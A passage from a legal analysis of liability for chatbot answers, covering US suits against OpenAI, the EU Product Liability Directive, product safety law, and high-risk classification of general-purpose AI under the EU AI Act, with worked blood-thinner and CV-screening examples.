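| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Judgment for the developer | Warnings were one of several reasons |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Tribunal decision against the deployer | Contract terms did not help |
| *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* | Pleadings | Not decided |

A July 2026 suit is closer to the blood-thinner example than any of these. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed seeking care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. He filed the suit in a California state court, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

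OpenAI cannot easily call this a forbidden use, because its terms let people ask about their health. It can argue that the user agreed not to treat the answers as a substitute for professional advice. He would probably reply that he was deciding whether he needed a professional, and that ChatGPT's answers persuaded him to wait.

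## Foreseeable use under European product liability and product safety law

European lawmakers have largely settled by statute whether a chatbot is a product, a question American judges are still deciding. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, defines software as a product and makes its manufacturer strictly liable for defects. It replaces a 1985 directive that does not mention software.

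### When and where the new rules apply

The new product liability rules cover products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, which would have left products launched that day outside both the old and new directives, so the EU corrected it in May. The new rules also cover a free chatbot if the developer supplies it as part of its business.

It is less clear whether the new rules cover a chatbot that Europeans were already using. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the European Parliament and Council treat a substantial software update as a new release. Where safety rules set no other threshold, an update is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. The update must also create a new hazard, change an existing one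 or increase the risk. Read literally, this test could leave a chatbot under the old rules because its new model was safer in every respect. Courts could avoid that odd result by treating each new model as a new product.

A directive binds governments, and one private party generally cannot rely on it against another until national law implements it. In August, the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished implementing the directive. Twelve more countries had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria looks certain to miss the deadline, because consultation on its draft ran until 12 November and *Neue Produkthaftung*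 (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the government had still not submitted a bill to parliament.

Someone injured in Vienna would therefore start from Austria's existing law, which defines a product as a physical thing. Austrian judges must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they may not be able to apply it to a cloud service. A claimant in Germany should not have this problem with a chatbot launched after the deadline.

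### Defective software or mere information

According to a recital of the Directive, software is a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. But the recital excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. A chatbot is software that produces information, so both parts of the recital seem to apply to it.

The exclusion matches a 2021 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *VI v Krone*. An Austrian newspaper recommended a horseradish poultice for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who kept it on for about three hours had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the false advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

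The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to apply this distinction to chatbots. It separates information that a system merely displays from information that the system generates through its own functions. The institute is an independent body whose earlier drafts influenced the Directive, so its interpretation carries some weight, but no court has to follow it.

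The institute's examples adapt the horseradish case. In the first, a user of a social media platform posts a remedy with a typing error, and the platform shows it to someone who follows it and is injured. The post counts as information, like the newspaper's advice. If the platform's AI instead generates the same faulty remedy from several sources, the platform is liable as the manufacturer of a defective system. The institute also finds a fault in the software if the AI selects the one faulty post out of many correct ones because its training has led it to favour long treatment times.

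By this test, a chatbot that composes an answer approving ibuprofen counts as software. A chatbot with a search tool is harder to classify. If it quoted a pharmacy's mistaken web page word for word, the developer could compare itself to the newspaper, unless the chatbot had chosen that page over better ones.

The developer could also argue that it provides a service, since the Directive does not cover services as such. To distinguish using a product from receiving a service, the institute compares someone who drives her own car with someone who takes a taxi. It proposes four questions for deciding who is using the software: who chose it for the task, who decided when to run it, who entered the input, and who was primarily responsible for checking the output. In the blood-thinner example, the woman chose the chatbot, decided when to open it and typed the question. She was also the only person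 in a position to check the answer, although she lacked the knowledge to do so. The institute doesn't treat such ignorance as an obstacle to counting someone as the user. In another of its examples, an app wrongly tells a woman with skin cancer not to worry, and the institute classes the app as a product.

If a nurse had asked the chatbot the question, the developer would still have supplied a product, but the nurse's advice to the patient would be a service.

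There are good arguments on the other side. The recital excludes information without distinguishing between text written by a person and text generated by a machine. The newspaper's reader and the woman with back pain were both hurt by believing a false claim about a remedy. The developer runs the model on its own servers and can change it at any time, which looks more like a continuing service than the sale of a car. The institute calls its test tentative and expects the Court of Justice to decide.

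The institute's position still seems stronger. In *Krone*, the newspaper worked as a newspaper should and the error was the columnist's, whereas a chatbot's error comes from the way the software runs. Lawmakers also named AI systems as products, and if generated text never counted toward a defect, a system that only writes text could hardly ever be defective.

If the court decides that a chatbot is a service rather than a product, claimants can fall back on *Veedfald* (2001). A Danish hospital had ruined a donor kidney with a defective fluid made by another hospital under the same authority. The authority was liable for the fluid as a product even though it had used the fluid only to treat a patient. A developer likewise makes the software it uses to provide its service. The institute doubts that this reasoning works where software and service are closely interwoven, as in a chatbot.

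### The safety people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Judges ask what the public at large may expect, so it does not matter that a particular user was unusually trusting. They must consider all the circumstances, including several listed in the article.

One listed factor is the product's presentation, including its labelling and instructions. The list does not mention advertising, but it is open-ended, and an advertisement plainly affects what people expect. Warnings are also part of the presentation, but under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". A developer could lower what the public may expect by building a chatbot that declines questions about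 drugs and explains why. A warning in the terms would do much less to lower it if the chatbot answered those questions anyway.

Another circumstance is the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after release. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. Developers of general-purpose models therefore cannot argue in their defence that nobody taught the model to do what it did. This matters most for features such as memory, which can make the same chatbot behave differently for two users.

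Courts also consider the specific needs of the group for whom the manufacturer intends the product, so the developer's stated use still has some influence. A chatbot sold to teenagers or to people managing an illness has to meet a higher standard than one for the general public. But a developer cannot lower the standard by saying that its product is for healthy adults, because it must also consider foreseeable use by other people.

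Defectiveness is usually judged as of the product's launch, but a later date applies if the manufacturer keeps control of the product, and the ability to supply updates counts as control. A chatbot developer therefore remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce. Releasing an improved version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so developers can fix a problem without conceding liability.

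None of this establishes how many errors make a product defective. The European Law Institute points out that software always has some flaws, unlike ordinary products, where flaws are the exception, and that an injury does not prove a defect. It is also unsettled whether judges may identify a defect by weighing a product's risks against its benefits, as many American courts do. The institute thinks a claimant may only need to show that the software poses a danger the public can reasonably expect it not to pose, without proving that the developer could have built it differently.

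### Misuse that is not unreasonable

Article 7 lists "reasonably foreseeable use" but not intended use. Recital 30 mentions the intended purpose as one of several factors in what the public may expect. A manufacturer's statement of intended use is therefore relevant, but it does not set the limits of the manufacturer's liability.

Under recital 31, foreseeable use includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. Neither the operator nor the child means to break a rule, and a manufacturer can predict both behaviours from ordinary human weakness. Accepting a fluent answer without checking it is a similar lapse, and the experiments on over-reliance suggest that it is at least as common as inattention at a machine.

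Recital 46 describes foreseeable use in more detail, in connection with the rules on proof. It covers the use described in the manufacturer's information, the ordinary use that follows from the product's design, and any use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". If a product has a text box that accepts any question and a model that answers it, health questions are an ordinary use by design, so a claimant might not need the argument about misuse.

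The word "lawful" should exclude a user who wants help poisoning someone. A user who asks for help with suicide breaks the developer's rules but in most of Europe does nothing unlawful, so a European court would probably not accept a ban in the developer's terms as proof that the use was unforeseeable. A user who spends hours defeating a safeguard has a weaker case, because a judge could find that misuse unreasonable.

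### Harm, evidence and proof

The Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm. Psychosis could qualify, but ordinary anxiety would not. It also covers the loss of private data and damage to property, unless the owner uses the property only for work. Claimants can recover medical costs and lost income, while compensation for pain depends on national law. The Directive excludes purely financial loss, so a person who loses money because of a chatbot's bad tax advice cannot recover it under the Directive. A health insurer that has paid a patient's hospital bill may be able to take over her claim, so a developer sued in Europe could well face an insurer with experienced lawyers.

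A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be difficult for someone who has only her own chat history. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. Judges must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and they can protect trade secrets. But the developer may have to compile new documents from its records, such as a table of how often the model approved dangerous drug combinations. The developer can also ask for the claimant's evidence, which might include her other conversations about the same pain.

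If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes this if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, and such rules may in time include duties under the AI Act. The presumption also applies to an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use, such as the recitals' example of an exploding glass bottle. The European Law Institute notes that this last rule requires some idea of what the product should never do. A claimant would say that a chatbot should never approve a combination that standard patient advice warns against. The developer would have to make the awkward argument that wrong answers are part of a chatbot's normal operation.

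If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely, and she does not have to explain how the AI system works. Developers can rebut all these presumptions. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and this may conflict with the Directive's ban on stricter national rules.

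Chatbots often only persuade, and a person then acts. Neither presumption settles whether that person's decision breaks the chain of causation. National law decides this, and the answer may differ between countries. The institute cites a 2020 principle that supports claimants, in which Christiane Wendehorst and Yannic Duller proposed treating people's foreseeable reactions to software, including their tendency to trust it too much, as part of how the software operates. A court that accepted this would require developers to account for reliance when designing software.

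Developers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while they controlled the product. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, so not testing does not help a developer. Finland plans to keep excluding this defence altogether.

### A model inside another company's product

If a pharmacy chain builds an assistant on a licensed model, the chain is the manufacturer of the assistant and the developer is the manufacturer of a component. If a defect in the model makes the assistant defective, an injured customer can claim full compensation from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the customer can also claim from its importer or authorized representative in the EU.

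The developer escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the chain's assistant or from the chain's instructions. It might succeed if the bleeding warning was missing because the chain had told the model to keep answers short. If the developer's usage policy required a pharmacist to review each recommendation and the chain skipped that step, the developer could also argue that the flaw lay in the assistant's design. That argument is weaker if the model had the drug interaction wrong. The two companies can divide the cost by contract, but their agreement does not affect the customer.

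Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds an exempt model into a product is still liable for the model's defects. The recitals describe open-source licences as letting anyone use and change the software freely, so a developer that restricts use to reduce the risk of harm, as Meta does with Llama, may lose the exemption. Courts will also have to decide whether a company acts commercially when it publishes a model free of charge to promote its other products.

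### The user's fault and the developer's terms

A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone who carelessly fails to install a safety update. Ignoring an instruction to check important answers is different, though a developer would argue otherwise. The user would still have to find the error, whereas an update removes a known danger. A third party's mistake doesn't reduce the developer's liability to the victim, so a developer whose model missed a drug interaction could not pay the patient less because a nurse had missed it too.

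Article 15 forbids contract terms that limit or exclude liability to the injured person under the Directive. National law cannot cap that liability either. A clause like the $100 cap in OpenAI's American terms would therefore have no effect on a claim under the Directive in any member state that has implemented it. The words "not medical advice" would matter only as evidence about how the product was presented or whether the user was careless.

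Claims outside the Directive, including most claims for financial loss, depend on national rules of contract and negligence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have harmonized disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, that Parliament is divided over bringing such rules back.

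### Product safety law and its doubtful reach

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), the General Product Safety Regulation, lets authorities act before anyone is injured. It covers products meant for consumers and those that consumers are likely to use under reasonably foreseeable conditions "even if not intended for them". A developer could not avoid the Regulation by labelling its chatbot "for professionals only" while letting anyone open an account.

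Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, companies may sell only products that are safe under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. Before launch, manufacturers must analyse and document the risks. They must also consider whether a product's appearance could lead people to use it in ways it wasn't designed for. The Regulation's examples are products that look like food or appeal to children. A chatbot that sounds like a doctor raises a similar concern, though lawmakers were probably thinking of physical products, such as scented candles that resemble cakes.

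It is doubtful whether the Regulation applies to pure software. It defines a product as "any item" and does not name software, although the Product Liability Directive, adopted a year later, does. Several of its duties, such as putting a serial number on the product or its packaging, suit physical goods. But the Regulation also requires manufacturers to consider "non-embedded items" that change how a product works, which seems to mean software, and it lists learning and predictive functions among the things to assess. In a recital to the AI Act, lawmakers described the Regulation as a safety net for AI systems that are related to products but are not high-risk. This leaves open whether the Regulation covers a chatbot unconnected to any physical product.

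Whether the Regulation covers chatbots affects compensation as well as enforcement. If it does, a developer that never assessed the risk of foreseeable health questions may have breached a mandatory safety rule, and a claimant could use that breach to obtain a presumption of defect.

### The blood-thinner case in Europe

Suppose the woman lives in Germany and used a chatbot launched in January 2027. Her question was a foreseeable use, whatever the terms said. The advertisement encouraged the public to expect sound answers about health. The danger of combining the two drugs was well known, so the developer could not argue that science had yet to reveal it. The chatbot's ability to learn would matter only in a case where, for example, it had forgotten an earlier mention of warfarin. As an ordinary adult, she does not belong to a special user group, but a product for the general public has to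 be reasonably safe for the many people who take common medicines.

The developer's best argument is that the chatbot almost always answers this question correctly. A judge might decide that nobody is entitled to expect perfection, particularly since pharmacists also make mistakes. The claimant could reply that a bottle that explodes is defective, however rarely this happens. Courts have not yet had to decide which comparison fits generated text. If the chatbot made the mistake regularly, the claimant would probably establish a defect, and her compensation would depend on the German rules on causation and her own carelessness.

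| Issue | American law | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chatbot a product? | Courts disagree | Software is; its answers may count as information |
| Must she show a safer design? | Yes in many states | Probably not |
| Can a warning replace a safer design? | State courts disagree | No, if the product is otherwise defective |
| Does a liability cap apply to her injury? | Not where courts follow the Third Restatement | No |
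| Who proves the defect? | Usually the claimant; in California the maker must justify a design that caused injury | The claimant, with help from presumptions |

The German result is most likely to differ from the result in a US state that requires proof of a reasonable alternative design. There the claimant could lose because she had no expert to show that an interaction check was practical, whereas a German court might need only evidence of what the chatbot did and what the public could expect. The difference is smaller in California, which has a consumer-expectations test. American claimants can usually obtain more of the company's documents before trial, and those who win may receive far more money, since juries can award large sums for pain and, in some cases, punitive damages.

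## When the EU AI Act treats a general-purpose system as high-risk

A German court would consider foreseeable uses only after the woman on warfarin had been injured, whereas the EU AI Act imposes duties before a system reaches the market. The strictest duties depend on what the provider intends the system for. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs, make human oversight possible and show that it is accurate enough for its purpose. The provider of an ordinary chatbot has much lighter duties, mainly to tell people they are talking to a machine.

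A system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices, or a safety component of such a product, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Article 6(2) covers the uses in Annex III, a closed list spanning eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and policing. Most entries apply to systems "intended to be used" for a particular task. A general-purpose chatbot can perform many of those tasks, but that alone does not show that its provider intends it to be used for them.

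### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as specified in the provider's instructions, promotional or sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Under Article 3(13), reasonably foreseeable misuse is use "not in accordance with" that purpose. Both definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up with the changes EU lawmakers made in July.

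By these definitions, no use can be both an intended purpose and a foreseeable misuse. Only the intended purpose determines whether a system is high-risk. Foreseeable misuse becomes relevant afterwards, when Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the risks of both normal use and such misuse. A provider whose system is not high-risk has no duty under Article 9 to consider misuse, however predictable it is. Under the Product Liability Directive, by contrast, a foreseeable use counts whether or not the manufacturer intended it.

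### The exclusion clause of 2022

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose AI. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added some in the version it adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under that text, general-purpose systems that could be used as high-risk systems, or as components of them, would have had to meet high-risk requirements, whatever their providers intended. The Commission was to adapt those requirements for general-purpose systems.

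But the Council would have exempted providers from the requirements if they explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or accompanying information. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it would not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse would also have had to take proportionate steps to stop it.

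A short passage in a provider's documents could therefore have removed a whole system from the strictest part of the Act. In April 2023, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, argued in a policy brief that developers should not be able to give up responsibility through a standard legal disclaimer. It warned that such disclaimers would shift the burden to smaller companies that lacked the access and resources to deal with the risks.

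The clause was perhaps less generous than its critics feared, because a developer could have lost the exclusion on the basis of its own usage figures. But the good-faith condition would have been hard to enforce against companies that avoided checking how their systems were used, and in 2022 few people knew from experience how widely the public would use such systems.

Lawmakers dropped both the clause and the rule it qualified. The final Act puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose *models*, while general-purpose *systems* fall under the ordinary test of intended purpose. Article 25 covers customers who put such a system to a high-risk use. The final text does not specify whether a provider can keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category just by excluding all high-risk uses, or what happens if the provider excludes none.

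### The draft guidelines of May 2026

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address both questions in paragraphs 10 to 12. In paragraph 10, the Commission repeats the definition of intended purpose and adds that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside it. In paragraph 11, it asks providers to describe the envisaged use, "leaving no ambiguity", and to list the contexts if there are many.

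Paragraph 12 applies this to general-purpose systems. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do. The Commission would look at the terms of service, usage policy, contracts, instructions, promotional material and technical documentation together.

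An exclusion in the terms also fails if the provider's "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" promotes the excluded use. Suppose a developer advertises an assistant "for every task at work" and its policy doesn't mention hiring. The assistant is high-risk under paragraph 12 because it can rank job applicants and people will foreseeably ask it to. If the developer bans ranking applicants but keeps a customer story about a recruiter who uses the assistant this way, the assistant is still high-risk. The ban probably works once the developer removes the story and states the ban consistently in its other materials.

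Many companies would have to change their marketing. DLA Piper (2026) observes that many general-purpose AI providers name human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions as uses, all of which touch on areas in Annex III.

Existing usage policies may not help providers much. OpenAI and Anthropic permit some high-stakes uses, rather than excluding them, if a suitable person reviews the output. Elsewhere in the draft, the European Commission states that human involvement does not affect whether a use falls within Annex III, because it cannot change what the system is for. A policy that allowed an assistant to rank applicants under a recruiter's supervision would therefore be evidence that the provider intended that use.

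Paragraph 12 can also be criticised for the opposite reason, that it is too lenient on providers. The Commission lists documents and promotion but does not ask whether the system refuses an excluded task. A developer could remove recruitment from its website and repeat the ban in every manual, while the assistant still ranks CVs as readily as before. A regulator might treat that behaviour as part of the "product positioning", but the definition in Article 3(12) refers to information that the provider supplies, and the model's behaviour does not easily fit that description.

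### Whether the draft stretches the statute

Paragraphs 10 and 12 look inconsistent. Under one, a foreseeable use outside the intended purpose is misuse, but under the other, a use's foreseeability helps bring it within that purpose.

Intended use and foreseeable use can be reconciled if the provider's exclusions come first. Suppose half of all recruiters paste CVs into the same assistant. If the provider has clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, these recruiters are misusing the assistant, and it does not become high-risk however many of them do so. But if the provider has offered the assistant for any task, they are using it as offered. Foreseeability then serves only to exclude uses nobody would attempt.

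This reading still treats a provider's silence as intention. DLA Piper writes that paragraph 12 "effectively creates a presumption" that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and that this may set a high bar. Dessislava Savova of Clifford Chance distinguishes between designing a system for a use and merely not preventing it, which leads to a similar objection. A provider that has never mentioned hiring has arguably not "specified" it, and a slogan about every task at work doesn't give the "specific context and conditions of use" that are also part of the definition.

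Other parts of the draft support the critics. In paragraph 77, the European Commission equates intended use with the purpose "as defined by the provider". A footnote on recruitment says that software for evaluating tenders is not high-risk merely because it could in theory evaluate a self-employed person's offer. The footnote is hard to reconcile with a rule that infers a system's purpose from what it can do, although tender software, unlike a general-purpose system, has a definite purpose.

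The critics can also point to a new ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July law that amended the AI Act. The ban covers AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It also covers systems for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose providers lack reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers evidently knew how to write a test based on foreseeable use, but they did not add one to Article 6 when they amended the Act.

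The best reply is that advertising a product for everything also states a purpose. Article 3(12) treats promotional material the same way as instructions, and it does not require a provider to name each use separately. Without a rule like paragraph 12, vaguer marketing would mean lighter duties. A company that sold a CV screener would have to meet every high-risk requirement, while a company that sold the same ability as one of a thousand unnamed features would have to meet none.

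The Act's wording also suggests that a general-purpose system can be high-risk even if it isn't marketed for a specialized use. According to recital 85, such systems may be used as high-risk systems "by themselves". Article 75(2) gives authorities a procedure for general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. This procedure would rarely apply if a provider could avoid the high-risk category by not naming a use.

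The rule on bare exclusions has a firmer basis in the Act than the rule on broad presentation. If a provider's terms forbid a use that its advertising promotes, the advertising is evidence of intended purpose under Article 3(12), and a court can weigh it against the terms without inferring anything from the provider's silence. The rule on broad presentation is easier to challenge because it attributes a purpose to a provider that may never have considered the use. The Court of Justice could accept the first rule and reject the second.

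### Legal weight and status of the guidelines

The Commission acknowledges in the draft that the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, are expected to follow them. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, advises that a provider that classifies a system differently from the guidelines will need documented reasons for its decision.

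The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, after the Act's deadline of 2 February. According to Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July and promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so by 5 December, so it may still change paragraph 12.

### An employee screens CVs

Suppose a company pays for a general-purpose assistant whose usage policy forbids evaluating job applicants. An employee in the company's HR department has 200 applications for one post. She pastes in the CVs and the job description, asks the assistant for the ten best candidates, and invites those ten to interview.

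Her request clearly falls under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers AI intended for recruitment or selection, including systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. In the draft, the European Commission applies this point to tools that produce scores, rankings or shortlists, even if a recruiter can override them. The output only has to appreciably influence the decision about who gets the job.

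Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system if the provider intends it only to perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make. Systems that profile people are never exempt. Choosing ten people from 200 by predicting how well they would do the job is profiling, so the exemption does not apply here.

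Small changes in how the assistant is used would change its classification. If the employee only wanted the CVs sorted into a searchable database, the Commission would treat this as a limited task that qualifies for exemption. If an applicant used the same assistant to tailor a CV to the vacancy, the use would fall outside point 4(a) because it happens outside the employer's selection process.

Responsibility for the ranking depends first on what the developer has said about the assistant.

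| Usage policy | Other materials | Likely position under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Does not mention recruitment | Offer the assistant for any task at work | High-risk from the start; the developer is the provider |
| Forbids evaluating applicants | Show recruiters ranking applicants | High-risk from the start; the developer is the provider |
| Forbids evaluating applicants | Repeat the ban and promote only other uses | Not high-risk as sold; the employer may become the provider |

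If the assistant was high-risk from the start, the developer should have met all the requirements for high-risk systems before selling it. The employer is then a deployer with lighter duties, such as following the instructions, assigning a competent person to oversee the system and telling applicants about its use. But if the developer's ban was clear and consistent, the employee's request was misuse, and Article 25 may make her employer responsible for meeting the developer's requirements.

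### How a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it modifies a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The provision expressly includes general-purpose systems. Article 25(1) also covers anyone who puts their own name on a system that is already high-risk or substantially modifies one.

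The employer in the example would have to set up a risk management process, write technical documentation, assess the system against the Act's requirements, register it in an EU database and monitor it in use. The provider of a recruitment tool can carry out the assessment itself, but an employer that knows nothing about how the developer trained the model could hardly complete the documentation honestly. In practice, most employers must stop using the assistant this way or buy a product made for recruitment.

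It is unclear whether one employee's prompt is enough to modify a system's intended purpose. The provider specifies that purpose in its documents, which an unusual prompt does not change. But deployers never write those documents, so if only changes to them counted, Article 25(1)(c) could hardly ever apply to a deployer who uses a system without reselling it.

The opposite reading, that every high-risk use by a deployer modifies the system's purpose, is also a problem because it leaves no room for simple misuse. Each time a company misused a system for an Annex III task, the misuse would create a new system with a new provider. A sensible test would look for a decision by the organisation, such as an instruction to staff, a standard prompt or a connection to its recruitment software. A single use by an employee who ignored company rules would not meet this test. The employer would be in a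 weaker position if managers knew about the practice and welcomed the time it saved.

In the draft, the Commission promises separate guidelines on Article 25. It also proposes to treat AI components, including linked AI agents, as one system if they jointly influence an individual decision. An employer could not avoid the rules by having one agent extract applicants' skills, a second score them and a third send the invitations.

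### What the original provider still owes

Once a customer has become the provider, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that specific system under Article 25(2). It must still cooperate with the new provider by supplying necessary information and reasonably expected technical access and assistance. Under the July amendments, a company that breaches this duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

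The original provider need not cooperate, however, if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. In the CV example, the developer that has consistently banned the use of its system to evaluate applicants does not have to give the employer any documents. Article 25 therefore keeps part of the 2022 exclusion clause, but the final Act omits both the Council's condition that the provider have no reason to expect misuse and the duty to act when it learns of misuse.

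The exception is oddly drafted because it sets aside all of paragraph 2, including the sentence that releases the original provider. On a literal reading, a developer that forbade high-risk uses would remain a provider alongside its customer, while one that allowed them would not. Lawmakers can't have meant to penalize the more cautious developer, and the exception's closing words mention only the duty to hand over documentation. A court would probably apply the exception only to the duty to cooperate.

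This result is poor for rejected applicants. The developer has excluded the use, so it owes nothing further under Article 25(2), and the employer has all of a provider's duties but little of the information it needs to carry them out. This allocation may be fair, since the employer chose to break the rules. But only the developer could have made the assistant decline to rank 200 people, and the Act gives it more reason to prohibit the use clearly in writing than to make the assistant refuse.

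### Who supervises general-purpose systems

The July amendments changed who enforces the Act against general-purpose systems. Under the new Article 75(1), set out in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, has exclusive competence when the same company or group developed both the model and the system. It is therefore responsible for chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Exceptions include products under Annex I and systems for the administration of justice.

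The AI Office's competence covers a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. In the CV example, the AI Office would investigate whether the developer's marketing had made the assistant high-risk, while a national authority would deal with the employer. The two authorities could reach different conclusions about the use of the assistant on the same 200 CVs. If the AI Office found that recruitment was part of the assistant's intended purpose, the employer would not have changed that purpose by using it for recruitment.

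A national authority with good reason to suspect the developer of an infringement can ask the AI Office to assess the matter. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. If the authority is investigating a high-risk system and cannot obtain information about the underlying model, the AI Office can enforce access and must pass on the relevant information within 30 days.

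Article 75(2) of the *EU AI Act*, which the July amendments left in place, covers general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. If national authorities have sufficient reason to consider such a system non-compliant, they must work with the AI Office to evaluate it. Because the AI Office alone now handles most systems built by the model's own developer, this procedure matters mainly when one company builds a general assistant on another's model.

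The words "can be used" in Article 75(2) set a lower threshold than "intended to be used" in Annex III. They determine which systems the authorities may examine jointly but do not make a system high-risk. An authority would still have to show that the high-risk use was part of the system's intended purpose to enforce the high-risk requirements.

### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. EU lawmakers postponed them in July, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the standard on quality management in October 2026 and are still working on the others.

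| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, including intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and the original bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, but not the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex I |

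Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act, so an employer that uses a general assistant to rank applicants does not yet become a provider, but data protection and discrimination law already apply to that ranking.

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption suits a chatbot less well than a scanner or a lift, because developers replace the models behind their chatbots several times a year. A new model would probably count as a significant change, so a chatbot launched in November 2027 might keep its exemption for only a few months.

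The law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that the draft guidelines and the postponement came out at the same time. Providers have more time to comply with the Commission's reading, but no authority can enforce the Annex III duties before December 2027, so courts are unlikely to test paragraph 12 soon.

### Why a question about ibuprofen may fall outside Annex III

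In the blood-thinner example, the developer's advertisement is strong evidence under Article 3(12) that health questions are part of the intended purpose, regardless of the terms. But the classification does not change, because answering an ordinary health question is not one of the uses listed in Annex III.

The Annex III entries that concern health are narrow. Point 5 includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance, and AI that classifies emergency calls or triages emergency patients. Annex III does not include every use that can injure someone. For example, asking a general-purpose model whether ibuprofen can be taken with warfarin fits none of these entries, though a wrong answer could lead to a hospital stay.

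Her situation could come closer to the list a week later if she felt faint and asked the chatbot whether to go to hospital, because its answer would resemble triage. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a chatbot that assesses the urgency of messages to emergency mental health services. The emergency service uses that chatbot, whereas hers only advises her at home. The draft does not address general chatbots that people consult before deciding whether to call for help, but a broad reading of paragraph 12 could cover them.

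Much legal and emotional reliance falls outside Annex III for the same reason. The entry on justice covers AI that assists courts and similar bodies, not AI that explains an eviction notice to a tenant. The entry on emotion recognition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it excludes a chatbot that infers loneliness from typed messages.

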